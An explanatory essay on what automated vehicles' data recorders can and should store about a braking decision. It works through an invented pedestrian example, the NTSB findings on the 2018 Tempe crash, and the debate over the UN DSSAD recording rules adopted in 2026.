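# Recording Decision Factors and Confidence Values in Automated Driving: What a Log Can Explain About a Braking Decision

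## How an automated vehicle decides to brake and what it can record

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while engaged. It brakes when its software computes that the vehicle is about to hit something. Before issuing a brake command, the software produces intermediate numbers and labels, such as how strongly a camera image resembles a person, how far away the object is, and how many seconds remain before impact. Each is a decision factor, meaning a value the system computes and uses, or supposedly uses, to decide whether to brake. New values replace the old ones many times a second, but the vehicle can save them with its sensor data so that people can read them later when investigating why it did or did not brake.

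Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a much narrower function. It brakes by itself when it computes that a collision is imminent and otherwise does not control the car, so cars with human drivers have it too. One vehicle can have both an ADS and AEB. The car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was a Volvo with factory-fitted AEB, to which Uber had added a developmental ADS. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the Volvo functions switched off automatically whenever the ADS was driving. The companies said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between two braking commands that arrived together. Uber later changed its radar frequency and agreed priorities with Volvo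 so that both systems could run at once. In a car where both run, a record has to show which system commanded the braking.

### One braking decision, stage by stage

In an invented example, a vehicle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian who is standing still in its lane, 36 m ahead. The vehicle carries a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Its software brakes if the combined probability that a pedestrian is there is at least 0.85 and less than 2.5 seconds remain before impact.

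The software in this case is modular, with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning that pass named values to one another. Uber's software was modular, as is Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware's developers publish the format of the messages between stages, for instance in *Perception*, so anyone can look up which values are available to record.

The vehicle first collects camera images, radar echoes and a lidar point cloud, which is a set of measured points in space. The Tempe vehicle had ten cameras, eight radars and one lidar. All of this data can be stored, though it takes far more space than the data from any later step. The capture time of each image matters too. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes an optional detector that waits for one image from each camera before it starts, then uses the latest image from each,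 even if it is old. Without separate capture times, a log entry from such a detector could pair a new lidar scan with an old image without showing the difference in age.

Detection turns the raw data into objects. For each object, a detector outputs a position, a class label (such as pedestrian, car or bicycle) and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the object or the label. For example, the camera detector might give the pedestrian 0.62, the radar detector 0.35 and the lidar detector 0.91. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This also applies to Autoware's class score, which Autoware calls a probability.

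All three scores are easy to save, but a log can miss weak detections because detectors discard objects that score below a threshold. In Autoware, one of the camera detectors keeps only objects that score at least 0.2, and the standard lidar detector uses a threshold of 0.35. If the log records only the detections that pass, its reader cannot know whether the lidar detector missed the pedestrian altogether or scored the pedestrian at 0.34 and discarded the result.

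Sensor fusion combines camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate of what is around the vehicle. Designs differ considerably. NTSB describes Uber's as a prioritisation scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and also depended on how recent an observation was. Autoware accepts up to twelve streams of detections, and a settings file marks which values from each stream the software may rely on. For example, a stream of lidar clusters can introduce a new object, but the software does not rely on the stream's values for size and orientation.

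The vehicle can store the combined estimate and the scores that went into it. It should also store the settings used to combine them, because different methods give different results from the same three scores. The plain average of 0.62, 0.35 and 0.91 is 0.63, which is below the 0.85 in the braking rule. A method that treats the three scores as separate pieces of evidence can give a result above 0.85.

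The tracking software links detections from successive moments into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and class. In the invented case, the track contains a pedestrian 36 m ahead with a speed of zero. Autoware's tracker gives each object an identity number and by default publishes its tracks ten times a second. At 15 m/s, the vehicle covers 1.5 m between two updates. The tracker predicts each object's position at the moment of publication, and it publishes that prediction even if no new detection has arrived. A logged position may therefore rest on a fresh measurement or mostly on extrapolation, and the log entry needs to show which.

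The next stage, path prediction, estimates where the object will go, partly from its class label. According to the NTSB, Uber's system generally assigned an object labeled "vehicle" in a travel lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", treated it as static, and considered it a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the automated vehicle's path. When an object's label changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Anyone reading that system's log would therefore need the whole sequence of labels, because the latest label alone could be misleading.

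For each object, Autoware's message from this stage to the planner has fields for an existence probability; class labels, each with a probability; position, speed and acceleration, with their uncertainties; and predicted paths, each with a confidence value. A log could record all of these fields directly. For the standing pedestrian, we assume a single predicted path, in which the pedestrian stays put.

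The risk estimate then turns distance and speed into a measure of urgency. The most common one is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until impact if present motion continues, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces back to a 1972 work by Hayward. In its simplest form it is distance divided by closing speed. The pedestrian is not moving, so the closing speed is just the vehicle's own speed:

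TTC = 36 m ÷ 15 m/s = 2.4 s

TTC does not show how hard the vehicle has to brake. Required deceleration does. It is the constant deceleration that would bring the vehicle to rest exactly at the object, and it equals speed squared divided by twice the distance:

required deceleration = (15 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 36 m) = 225 ÷ 72 ≈ 3.1 m/s²

Situations with the same TTC can require different decelerations. If speed and distance both double, to 30 m/s and 72 m, the TTC is still 2.4 s, but the required deceleration doubles to about 6.3 m/s². Brake delay also increases the required deceleration. If the brakes take half a second to respond at the original 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 7.5 m in that time, and stopping in the remaining 28.5 m takes about 3.9 m/s².

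There are many other measures, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of the field, indexes dozens of them. One is time-to-brake, the time left before braking has to start. If the vehicle can brake at no more than 7 m/s², it needs about 16 m to stop from 15 m/s, so in the invented case it could wait another 1.3 s. A system may compute several measures and act on only one. If the log lists them all without marking the one the planner used, a reader may not be able to tell which measure led to the braking.

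The planner chooses how to respond to the risk. In the invented case, the TTC is below 2.5 s, and the vehicle brakes if the fused probability is at least 0.85. Uber's planner was much more complex. According to the NTSB, Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a deceleration that changed faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and computed another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay out of concern about false alarms. If the hazard remained after one second, the software braked up to its limit if this would avoid the collision. If it would not, the software sounded a warning and began to slow the vehicle gradually.

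The invented pedestrian example requires braking at 3.1 m/s², well below that limit. In a case above the limit, a log could contain flawless perception values and still not show why the vehicle went a full second without braking, because the delay came from a timer in the planner. A useful log therefore has to include the planner's state, with the limits and timers that applied at that moment.

In the last step, the driving software sends a braking request to an electronic brake control, according to the technology site BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. The braking system sets the force, while anti-lock and stability functions work to prevent skidding. The vehicle can store both the deceleration the software requests and the deceleration the vehicle achieves, which are separate values. The timing can also be uncertain. In the Tempe data, according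 to the NTSB, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took the steering wheel.

### The decision as a log entry

Here are the values from the invented case in the form of a single log entry. Call it the worked record.

| Field | Stored value |
| --- | --- |
| Timestamp | 14:07:32.4 |
| Software version | 5.2.1 |
| Vehicle speed | 15 m/s |
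| Confidence, camera | 0.62 |
| Confidence, radar | 0.35 |
| Confidence, lidar | 0.91 |
| Class label | pedestrian |
| Track | object 118, 36 m ahead, speed 0 m/s |
| Predicted path | stationary, in the vehicle's lane |
| Time-to-collision | 2.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 3.1 m/s² |
| Fused probability at least 0.85? | yes |
| Time-to-collision below 2.5 s? | yes |
| Command | brake |

The version number, like the rest, is fictitious, but a real log would need one. The NTSB's account of Uber's software applies only to version 2018.071.3p1. By the time Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it had changed the path prediction and the handling of emergencies. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it no longer had the one-second pause. The same row of stored labels would have led to different behaviour under the new software.

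One tenth of a second before the entry's timestamp, the vehicle was 37.5 m from the pedestrian and the TTC was exactly 2.5 s, which does not satisfy a rule that requires less than 2.5 s. If this software updates ten times a second, the entry marks the first update at which the TTC condition held. A reader who knows the rule can therefore use the record to explain why the vehicle braked when it did, which would not be possible with a list of speeds and brake pressures.

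The line for fused probability is less informative because it records only whether the value passed the 0.85 threshold, not by how much.

A developer who wanted to store such entries could reuse some fields from the data dictionary of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The dictionary has standard fields for an object's classification, the confidence associated with the object, and the sensors that supplied the measurements. The confidence and sensor fields are optional.

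### When the system has no stages

All of this assumes a modular system. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or control commands, and it may have no such intermediate values. It computes large arrays of numbers between the camera pixels and the path, but no developer has assigned any of them a meaning such as "pedestrian" or "2.4 seconds". For a vehicle with such a model, the worked record would still contain the timestamp, version, speed and command, and the vehicle could store the sensor data with them, but the rows for intermediate values would be empty.

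Developers can fill those rows by training the network to output object labels and confidence scores alongside the path. The resulting log may look just like that of a modular system, even though the labels and scores may not affect braking. In a modular system, the braking rule uses the fused probability and no longer fires if it drops to 0.5. In an end-to-end model, the label may be only a side output, which developers could delete from the finished model without changing how the vehicle drives. The label and path come from the same internal computation, but the path need not depend on the label. Such a model could output "pedestrian, 0.91" and brake because of a shadow next to the pedestrian.

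In practice, the designs overlap. Autoware is modular, but one of its optional detectors processes camera and lidar data together in a single network. That detector produces one joint score, so a log can't store separate camera and lidar scores. A modular system can therefore still lose some of the decision factors within a stage.

### Three kinds of record

Whether a value survives also depends on where the vehicle writes it. The oldest relevant device is the event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says the device is meant to help crash investigators understand how the vehicle was moving just before the event. NHTSA's 2006 rule called for 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second.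 The current rule requires 20 seconds at ten samples a second, and manufacturers must phase it in between September 2028 and September 2031.

Over the last 2.4 seconds before an impact, that is the difference between about five samples and 24. The 24 samples would trace the braking much more finely, but they would still cover speed, braking and throttle, with no confidence score. The EDR may also have no data at all. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, which a collision with a pedestrian may not be. If the vehicle in the worked record stops in time, there is no crash and so no EDR record of why it braked hard in the middle of a street.

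UN rules require vehicles with ADS to have a recording function called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of those rules in June 2026. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on what the DSSAD should contain, compare it to an aircraft's black box. The DSSAD logs time-stamped flags that show whether the ADS was in control, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, whether it asked a person to take over, and whether it detected a collision or a severe fault. Certain events also trigger a more detailed recording over time. These cover a wider range than the events that trigger an EDR, and include collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

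The developer's own logs are by far the largest records, and can hold the raw sensor data and every message between the stages. In the Tempe investigation, Uber gave the NTSB a summary of when its system had detected the pedestrian, how it had classified her and what paths it had predicted. At the investigators' request, the company also supplied a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which they used to build their timeline. A problem with data recording could make Uber's ADS disengage and return control to the operator. Such logs are difficult for outsiders to access, and the investigators learned about the classifications and predicted paths from the company whose vehicle they were investigating.

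### Four views of what to store

The standards body SAE notes in its recommended practice for automated driving system (ADS) data loggers that, in a vehicle without a driver, "the ADS itself could be the only witness" of a collision. A standard example is the Molly problem, posed by the International Telecommunication Union and retold in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021). A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. The problem is to decide what the vehicle should have stored.

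One view is that the vehicle should record only what it did: its speed, its braking and whether the ADS was in control. Others would also record the decision factors, shown in the middle rows of the worked record. A third proposal is to store enough to run the decision again: the sensor inputs, the exact software version and its settings. An investigator could then repeat the decision, or change one input and see whether the vehicle still brakes. A fourth is to have the driving model output the reasons for its decision as readable text.

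The disagreement is over whether a logged value such as "time-to-collision 2.4 s" shows why the vehicle braked or only what its software had computed at the time. Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as any intelligible piece of information that serves as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. The logged value easily meets that definition. A faithful explanation must also identify what actually produced the decision, not merely something plausible.

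## The case for recording what the vehicle did and leaving out why

Some professional crash investigators support a small record. The Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), the British research company behind Chen and Hynd's report, recommended to the UN working group on the DSSAD in March 2025 that perception and action data be stored, but not data from the planning module.

TRL listed 24 items for the time-series data, which the vehicle samples repeatedly over the seconds around an event. They include camera images, the braking and steering that the ADS requested, and the vehicle's motion. None of the 24 is a class label, a confidence score, a fusion method or a TTC. If the worked record followed this list, it would keep the speed of 15 m/s and the command to brake, and add pictures of the pedestrian. It would omit the three confidence scores, the label, the TTC and both lines of the braking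 rule. A reader would see that the vehicle braked while a person was standing in its lane, but would have to infer that it braked because of the person.

According to Chen and Hynd, TRL's engineers started from the data available in an automated vehicle, and its collision investigators then separated the "must haves" from the "nice to haves". TRL drafted a specification for each priority item, weighing the item's usefulness to investigators against the extra recording work for manufacturers. It also checked existing standards to confirm that vehicles could supply the data.

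### What behaviour alone can settle

Some facts that matter after a crash, such as who was driving, do not depend on the software's reasons. In Great Britain, if the DSSAD shows that the ADS was in control, legal liability falls on the Authorised Self-Driving Entity (the company that answers for how the vehicle drives) rather than the person on board, whatever the software's confidence score was.

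The safety standard in the new UN rules also mostly concerns how the vehicle behaves. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, quotes the draft as requiring an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Someone applying that standard to the worked record needs to know when the pedestrian came into view, how far away the vehicle was, how fast it was going and when it began to brake. A careful driver would brake for a person standing 36 m ahead, whatever score the camera detector gave. The Alliance fairly objects that nobody has defined an objective measure of a competent and careful driver, but a log of confidence scores would not provide one.

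Behaviour data can sometimes locate a fault too. Suppose the software in the worked record requests the 3.1 m/s² that it needs and the brakes deliver only 2.0 m/s². The vehicle now needs about 56 m to stop, and it reaches the pedestrian while still travelling at 9 m/s:

impact speed = √(15² − 2 × 2.0 × 36) = √81 = 9 m/s

A log with both the requested and the achieved deceleration would show that the software requested enough braking but the brakes didn't deliver it. The investigator could then examine the brakes without looking at any perception values. TRL's framework for using the data involves this kind of comparison, to find mismatches between the ADS's intended action, the vehicle's actual behavior and the manufacturer's safety claims.

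The small record also works for any kind of driving software, an advantage I expect to become more important as designs change. An end-to-end model may have no fused probability to store, but it still has camera images, a speed and a brake command. A rule requiring confidence scores would have to either ban such models or exempt them. The UN regulation on event data recorders in cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, already exempts manufacturers from recording a data element, or adding equipment to produce it, if the vehicle has no system or sensor designed to provide it. The same exemption for confidence scores could mean that the designs that are hardest to understand record the least information.

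### Images against object data

TRL left some data out partly to limit the volume recorded. A planner may compare many possible paths at every update, and a log of them all would grow quickly.

TRL preferred images for recording the vehicle's surroundings because they can serve as ground truth for what was really there, while object data show only the system's interpretation. If every detector misses a pedestrian in the lane, a reader who has only the object list won't know the pedestrian was there, but the images would show them.

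This is a good argument for storing images but a weaker one for leaving out the object data, because an investigator who wants to know whether the system was mistaken has to compare that data with what was actually on the road. Images are also limited as ground truth, since in darkness or low sun a lidar may register a person who barely shows up in the picture. In the worked record, the lidar detector scores the pedestrian at 0.91 and the camera detector at 0.62. With the images alone, an investigator might conclude that the vehicle could not have detected someone whom one of its sensors had picked up clearly.

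Storing images does not clearly take less data either. Suppose an entry like the worked record takes 1 kilobyte, a compressed camera image takes 200 kilobytes, and the vehicle stores ten of each per second for 14 seconds. The entries for one object then total 140 kilobytes, and the images from one camera total 28 megabytes. In a street with 100 tracked objects, the entries would total 14 megabytes, still half the size of the images. These sizes are assumptions, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the order. A specification described by ITU (2022) makes the opposite choice to TRL's and concentrates on the outputs of the perception system to keep storage and transmission small.

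So storing decision factors is probably less of a burden than getting manufacturers to agree on what each value means and checking that they have implemented those definitions. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this would cost. According to the Alliance, the preamble to the draft global rules acknowledges a lack of quantitative data on costs.

TRL prefers images, but its motorway scenario depends on information that images cannot provide. TRL wrote its incident scenarios to show why investigators need each kind of data, and this one relies on when the ADS detected the objects around it. Images show when an object came into view, which may be well before the system detected it.

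Knowing when the system first detected the pedestrian helps an investigator find the fault. In a hypothetical variant of the worked record, the vehicle never brakes and hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s, although the pedestrian was in plain view from 105 m away, 7 seconds before impact. If the system first detected the pedestrian at 36 m, it had lost 4.6 seconds, and the investigator should look at perception. If it detected the pedestrian at 90 m and drove on, perception worked at least in part, and the investigator should look at what happened next. The images would be identical in both cases, so TRL needs some of the object data, which it trusts less than images, to work through its own example.

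### What the UN adopted in June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which writes vehicle rules under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), endorsed a guidance document on the recorder in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). At its session of 22–26 June 2026, the forum adopted text written as binding rules in two forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two have largely parallel content but belong to different treaties.

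The June vote did not bring No. 185 into force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's member states on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the countries in GTR No. 26's treaty, which include the United States, are expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into national law, and that a country that decides it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing. No. 26 therefore does not by itself oblige a US manufacturer to install a DSSAD.

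Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This makes the recorder more important, because a regulator that accepts a manufacturer's argument that a vehicle is safe needs some way to find out later whether the argument was right.

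The recording rules are in Annex 8 of the UN Regulation and Annex 6 of the GTR. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* lists time-stamped events, including when the vehicle leaves the conditions the ADS can handle and when the ADS falls back to a safer state. The time-series data include vehicle dynamics and sensor information.

A correction of April 2026, in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. At a steady 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 105 m in the 7 seconds before the event. If it hit the pedestrian in the worked record, the images would therefore include the point, 36 m before the pedestrian, where it should have braked. On a motorway at 30 m/s, they would cover the last 210 m.

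The rules also moved somewhat beyond a pure record of behaviour. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK sought an entry for "detected objects" in *DSSAD* (2026), a proposal of 4 February. The UK had earlier commissioned TRL's case for images. The working group approved definitions for detected objects the same month, according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

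How much this adds depends on which fields the entry contains. The published summaries of the working documents name no fields and do not mention confidence. They show that the group agreed on what a detected object is, but not whether a manufacturer must store the object's class, its distance or the detector's score for it. The February papers may also differ from the final text, since UNECE's *Information on the amendments* (2026) lists further changes to the data recording specifications before the June vote.

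A list of detected objects would still be useful without confidence scores. For the example record, it could show that the system had detected something 36 m ahead, though it would omit the scores of 0.35 from the radar and 0.91 from the lidar.

### What sets off a recording

The recorder saves detailed data only when something triggers it, so the choice of trigger matters as much as the list of fields. A collision is the obvious trigger. Chen and Hynd also wanted data on near misses and emergency manoeuvres, which are harder to define.

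In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argue that hard braking is a poor recording trigger for lorries and buses. They consider it an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive for a recorder that has to keep time-series data for several months. They also consider two other existing triggers unreliable, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of its safety systems. They propose using detected collisions together with either an optional trigger from the airbag and restraint system or a new, independent one. The associations have an interest in fewer recordings, but the engineering problem is real, because a recorder with limited memory that stores every hard stop will eventually have to discard more important data.

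In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a time-to-collision (TTC) trigger for cars. This could let the recorder capture near misses, because TTC can fall to a dangerous level without a collision. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rulemaking, lists the proposal next to a position paper on the idea from the same two associations.

A simple threshold would also catch a lot of ordinary driving. Take a car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and comes to rest 2 m behind a stationary queue. At speed v, it still has v²/4 metres of braking to do plus the 2 m gap, so its TTC is

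TTC = (2 + v²/4) ÷ v

The TTC falls to about 1.4 s when the car has slowed to 2.8 m/s, and rises again as it stops. A trigger set at 1.5 s would therefore fire at an uneventful red light. The designer could ignore speeds below 5 m/s, the speed at which the TTC in this example is still 1.65 s, or could also require hard braking. Each extra condition removes some false triggers but may also exclude some true near misses.

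The titles of the group's 2026 papers, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, refer to recording intervals and heavy-vehicle triggers but not to a TTC trigger, which is weak evidence about whether the group kept it. According to the notes of the February session, the group had not yet settled the recording interval for automatic emergency braking, so how to treat hard braking without a crash was still undecided a few months before the vote.

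### A first phase

The small record may be expanded later. Japan proposed additional data elements for a second phase on 30 January 2026, and the European Commission made its own proposal on 4 February, both before the first rules had reached a vote. After the 2026 spring session, the group responsible for the ADS rules put the DSSAD on its list of existing items that need amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan for the second phase, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. A government that wants confidence scores in the record could therefore propose them, but on this timetable a rule would take years.

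The UN text is one of several attempts to standardise these records. SAE's recommended practice for ADS data loggers, J3197, gives manufacturers common definitions and output formats for data stored when an event crosses a trigger threshold. Like the UN design, it relies on triggers, but it is voluntary.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is binding but narrower, applying to fully automated vehicles. Its subjects include event data recorders for automated vehicles. According to its opening recital, the driving systems in other automated vehicles are approved under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. A car that drives itself on a motorway and hands back control at the exit would therefore fall under a different recording rule from a driverless robotaxi. No. 185 could put both under one rule.

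### Who may read the data

Older crash recorders protect privacy by omitting data. The UN rules for EDRs exclude the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. Such a device could not store the time in the first row of the worked record, 14:07:32.4. An amendment, UNECE's *UN R160* (2026), widens the exclusion from the driver to "any user", since some of the vehicles it covers can operate without a driver.

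A DSSAD has to record when control passed between the ADS and a person, because an investigator needs those times to establish which of them was driving at the moment of a crash. Since the device must store the times, the privacy question is who can read them.

The Alliance criticized the draft GTR for giving "authorized entities" access to DSSAD data without defining who they are, what legal process they must follow or what would stop them from misusing the data. In the United States, such access raises issues under state privacy laws and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Alliance also objected to making some of the data, including location, available through the vehicle's infotainment screen. It still urged the US government to vote for the GTR.

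Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* addresses part of the complaint. Authorities should be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. A public standard would let investigators read the data without the manufacturer's software, but it would not establish which investigators have the right to do so. The vehicle's display would show when the ADS was switched on and off, with access to the timestamps restricted to comply with data protection law. The forum expects to consider the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

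Privacy is a weaker argument for the small record than one might expect. Fourteen seconds of street images can include the faces and number plates of people who have nothing to do with the event, while a camera confidence of 0.62 identifies nobody. A regulator concerned only with privacy would rather drop the images and keep the scores.

Commercial secrecy is a reason to leave out scores, thresholds and fusion settings, because they reveal how a company's software works and where it is weak. The Alliance's concerns about trade secrets are mostly about the safety case and other documents that manufacturers would submit, more than the DSSAD. But it also warns that the recorder's data would add to a large body of evidence, including safety documents and incident reports, that US courts could order a company to hand over in a lawsuit. The Alliance asks for limits on disclosure and for protection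 against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court.

A manufacturer has an understandable reason to prefer a small record. If the vehicle hits the pedestrian and the log contains "lidar 0.91", a lawyer for the pedestrian's family will show the jury that number, whether or not the score meant what it appears to mean. The family has the same reason to want it stored. Secrecy is a more convincing reason to control access to decision factors, perhaps by encrypting them or limiting them to safety investigators, than never to record them.

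### Near misses and late braking

Suppose the vehicle in the worked record does not detect the pedestrian and continues at 15 m/s. When it is 6 m, or 0.4 seconds, away, the pedestrian jumps back onto the pavement. The vehicle has made a potentially fatal error, but there is no collision, hard braking or fallback. The DSSAD would hold a flag showing that the ADS was on. Without a trigger, there would be no images or time series.

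A TTC trigger might not help, because the vehicle can compute the TTC only to an object it has detected, and here it has not detected the object. Such a trigger works best for near misses in which the system detected the danger, and might not fire in the others. Reporting rules may also miss the event, because the thresholds the Alliance describes include medical attention for an injury and damage that requires a tow truck.

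When a vehicle misses a pedestrian, something else has to detect them. The near-miss specification that ITU describes allows for this because it combines data from several vehicles and from roadside infrastructure. A roadside sensor could register the pedestrian, but the crossing must have one, and its data must be linked to the vehicle's.

A collision poses a different problem. Suppose the vehicle brakes for the pedestrian a second late, when it is 21 m away instead of 36 m. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 5.4 m/s², but the brakes can manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 7.5 m/s. The collision triggers the recorder, which stores good images, an accurate speed trace and the exact time of the brake request.

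At least four different faults could produce that record:

| Why the vehicle braked a second late | Images, speed and brake request | What a list of detected objects could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detectors first reported the pedestrian at 21 m | Pedestrian in the lane, braking from 21 m | The pedestrian appears only at 21 m |
| The detectors reported the pedestrian earlier, but the fused probability reached 0.85 only at 21 m | The same | The pedestrian appears earlier, unless the list omits uncertain objects |
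| The software overestimated the distance by 16 m, so the TTC fell below 2.5 s too late | The same | The pedestrian appears earlier; the error is visible only if the list includes distances |
| A timer in the planner held back the braking for one second | The same | The pedestrian appears earlier, with no sign of the timer |

From behaviour alone, an investigator cannot tell whether the system missed a pedestrian or detected one and did not act. The "detected objects" entry could separate the first row from the other three if it includes uncertain objects. To tell those three apart, an investigator needs distances, fused probabilities and the planner's state, and TRL's list omits at least the last two.

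Supporters of a minimal record can argue that the DSSAD only has to show that something went wrong, because investigators can then use the developer's own logs to find out why, as they did after the Tempe crash. This is reasonable when the developer has kept the logs and is willing to share them. However, it makes investigators rely for the explanation on the company that it could harm most.

The cause matters beyond the one crash because every vehicle with the same software may have the same fault. The remedy for the first row is work on the detectors, for the second a change to the fusion method or the threshold, and for the third a correction to the distance estimate. For the last row, deleting a timer might be enough. A regulator deciding whether to accept a software update as the remedy would have to know which of these faults the update was meant to fix.

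## The case for recording confidence, fusion, classification and time-to-collision

The four faults that could make the vehicle brake a second late all produce the same images, speed and brake request, but different decision factors. The strongest argument for storing these factors is that an outsider can then work out which stage failed without relying on the manufacturer.

Take the moment when the late-braking vehicle was 36 m from the pedestrian and should have started to brake. Depending on the fault, its log might contain these values:

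| Why the vehicle did not brake at 36 m | Fused probability | Distance and TTC | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detectors missed the pedestrian | No entry | No entry | No hazard |
| The fused probability was too low | 0.70 | 36 m, 2.4 s | Probability below 0.85 |
| The software overestimated the distance by 16 m | 0.90 | 52 m, 3.5 s | TTC not below 2.5 s |
| A timer held back the braking | 0.90 | 36 m, 2.4 s | Timer running |

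The wrong distance is the hardest of these faults to spot because the entry is internally consistent. At 15 m/s, a vehicle does take 3.5 s to travel 52 m. But the speed trace shows that the vehicle travelled only 36 m from that moment until it hit the pedestrian, who had not moved. So the investigator needs the record of the vehicle's behaviour as well as the decision factors.

### Flight recorders for robots

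Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data". They considered the recorder critical to finding out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and thought the public was unlikely to trust such machines without it.

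*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that the aircraft recorders introduced in 1958 stored navigation data and the movements of the controls. Later recorders added the condition of components and the autopilot's settings, such as the selected altitude, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. This is a fair precedent for recording more than a car's behaviour. But an altitude setting is much easier to interpret than a confidence score, because a pilot chose it and everyone agrees on what it measures.

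The same paper contains a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The standard's recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the resulting movements and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. In one sample record, a wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05, the other two read 0.23 and 0.15, and the stored decision is a code with the words "obstacle detected". A reader can check that reason against the readings, but the record does not include the detection threshold, so nobody can tell whether 0.15 alone would have been enough.

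The draft makes the decision, its reason and the robot's version number all optional. It also suggests storing short-range sensor readings every two seconds by default. The vehicle in the worked record travels 30 m in that time, so a car would need to record them much more often.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the approach. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing witnesses and reading the black box data. The trial was a way to develop the procedure, but it is weak evidence that such a record would explain a real accident, because the same project designed both the recorder and the accident.

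Winfield also worked on IEEE 7001, the transparency standard that the engineering body IEEE published in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the draft standard, treats transparency as measurable and testable. It sets out separate levels of transparency for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A passenger may only want to know that the vehicle braked for a pedestrian, but an investigator needs the values that led to the braking command.

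*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that a developer can use IEEE 7001 to assess a finished system or to specify, before building a system, how transparent it must be. For decision factors, specifying early matters more than assessing the finished system, because some designs never compute a separate score for each sensor, and a recorder added later can't log a score that doesn't exist.

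### The Molly Problem

The Molly Problem, which came out of the ITU focus group on AI for driving, describes a girl who is hit by an unoccupied self-driving vehicle when there are no witnesses. It omits how the collision happened so that people would have to consider the many ways it could have happened. ITU (2020) presented the problem to the UN working party on automated vehicles and suggested that vehicle recorders should collect more data.

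The group also surveyed the public. Balcombe (2022), who chaired the group, reported that 96% of respondents expected the driving software to be able to recall whether it had detected Molly, 91% whether it had detected her as a human, and 93% when it had identified the collision risk. If software could not recall such information, 73% would prohibit it from driving.

These answers support storing detections, class labels and some measure of risk over time, but none of the questions Balcombe reported was about confidence scores or fusion. The sample was also small when the organisers first presented results in 2020, with 300 responses according to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*. They had circulated the survey before a panel discussion on the subject. People can also easily want more data when it costs them nothing. In a related study of how vehicles should behave after a collision, described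 in ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), people were much less willing to pay for the technology than to say they preferred vehicles that had it.

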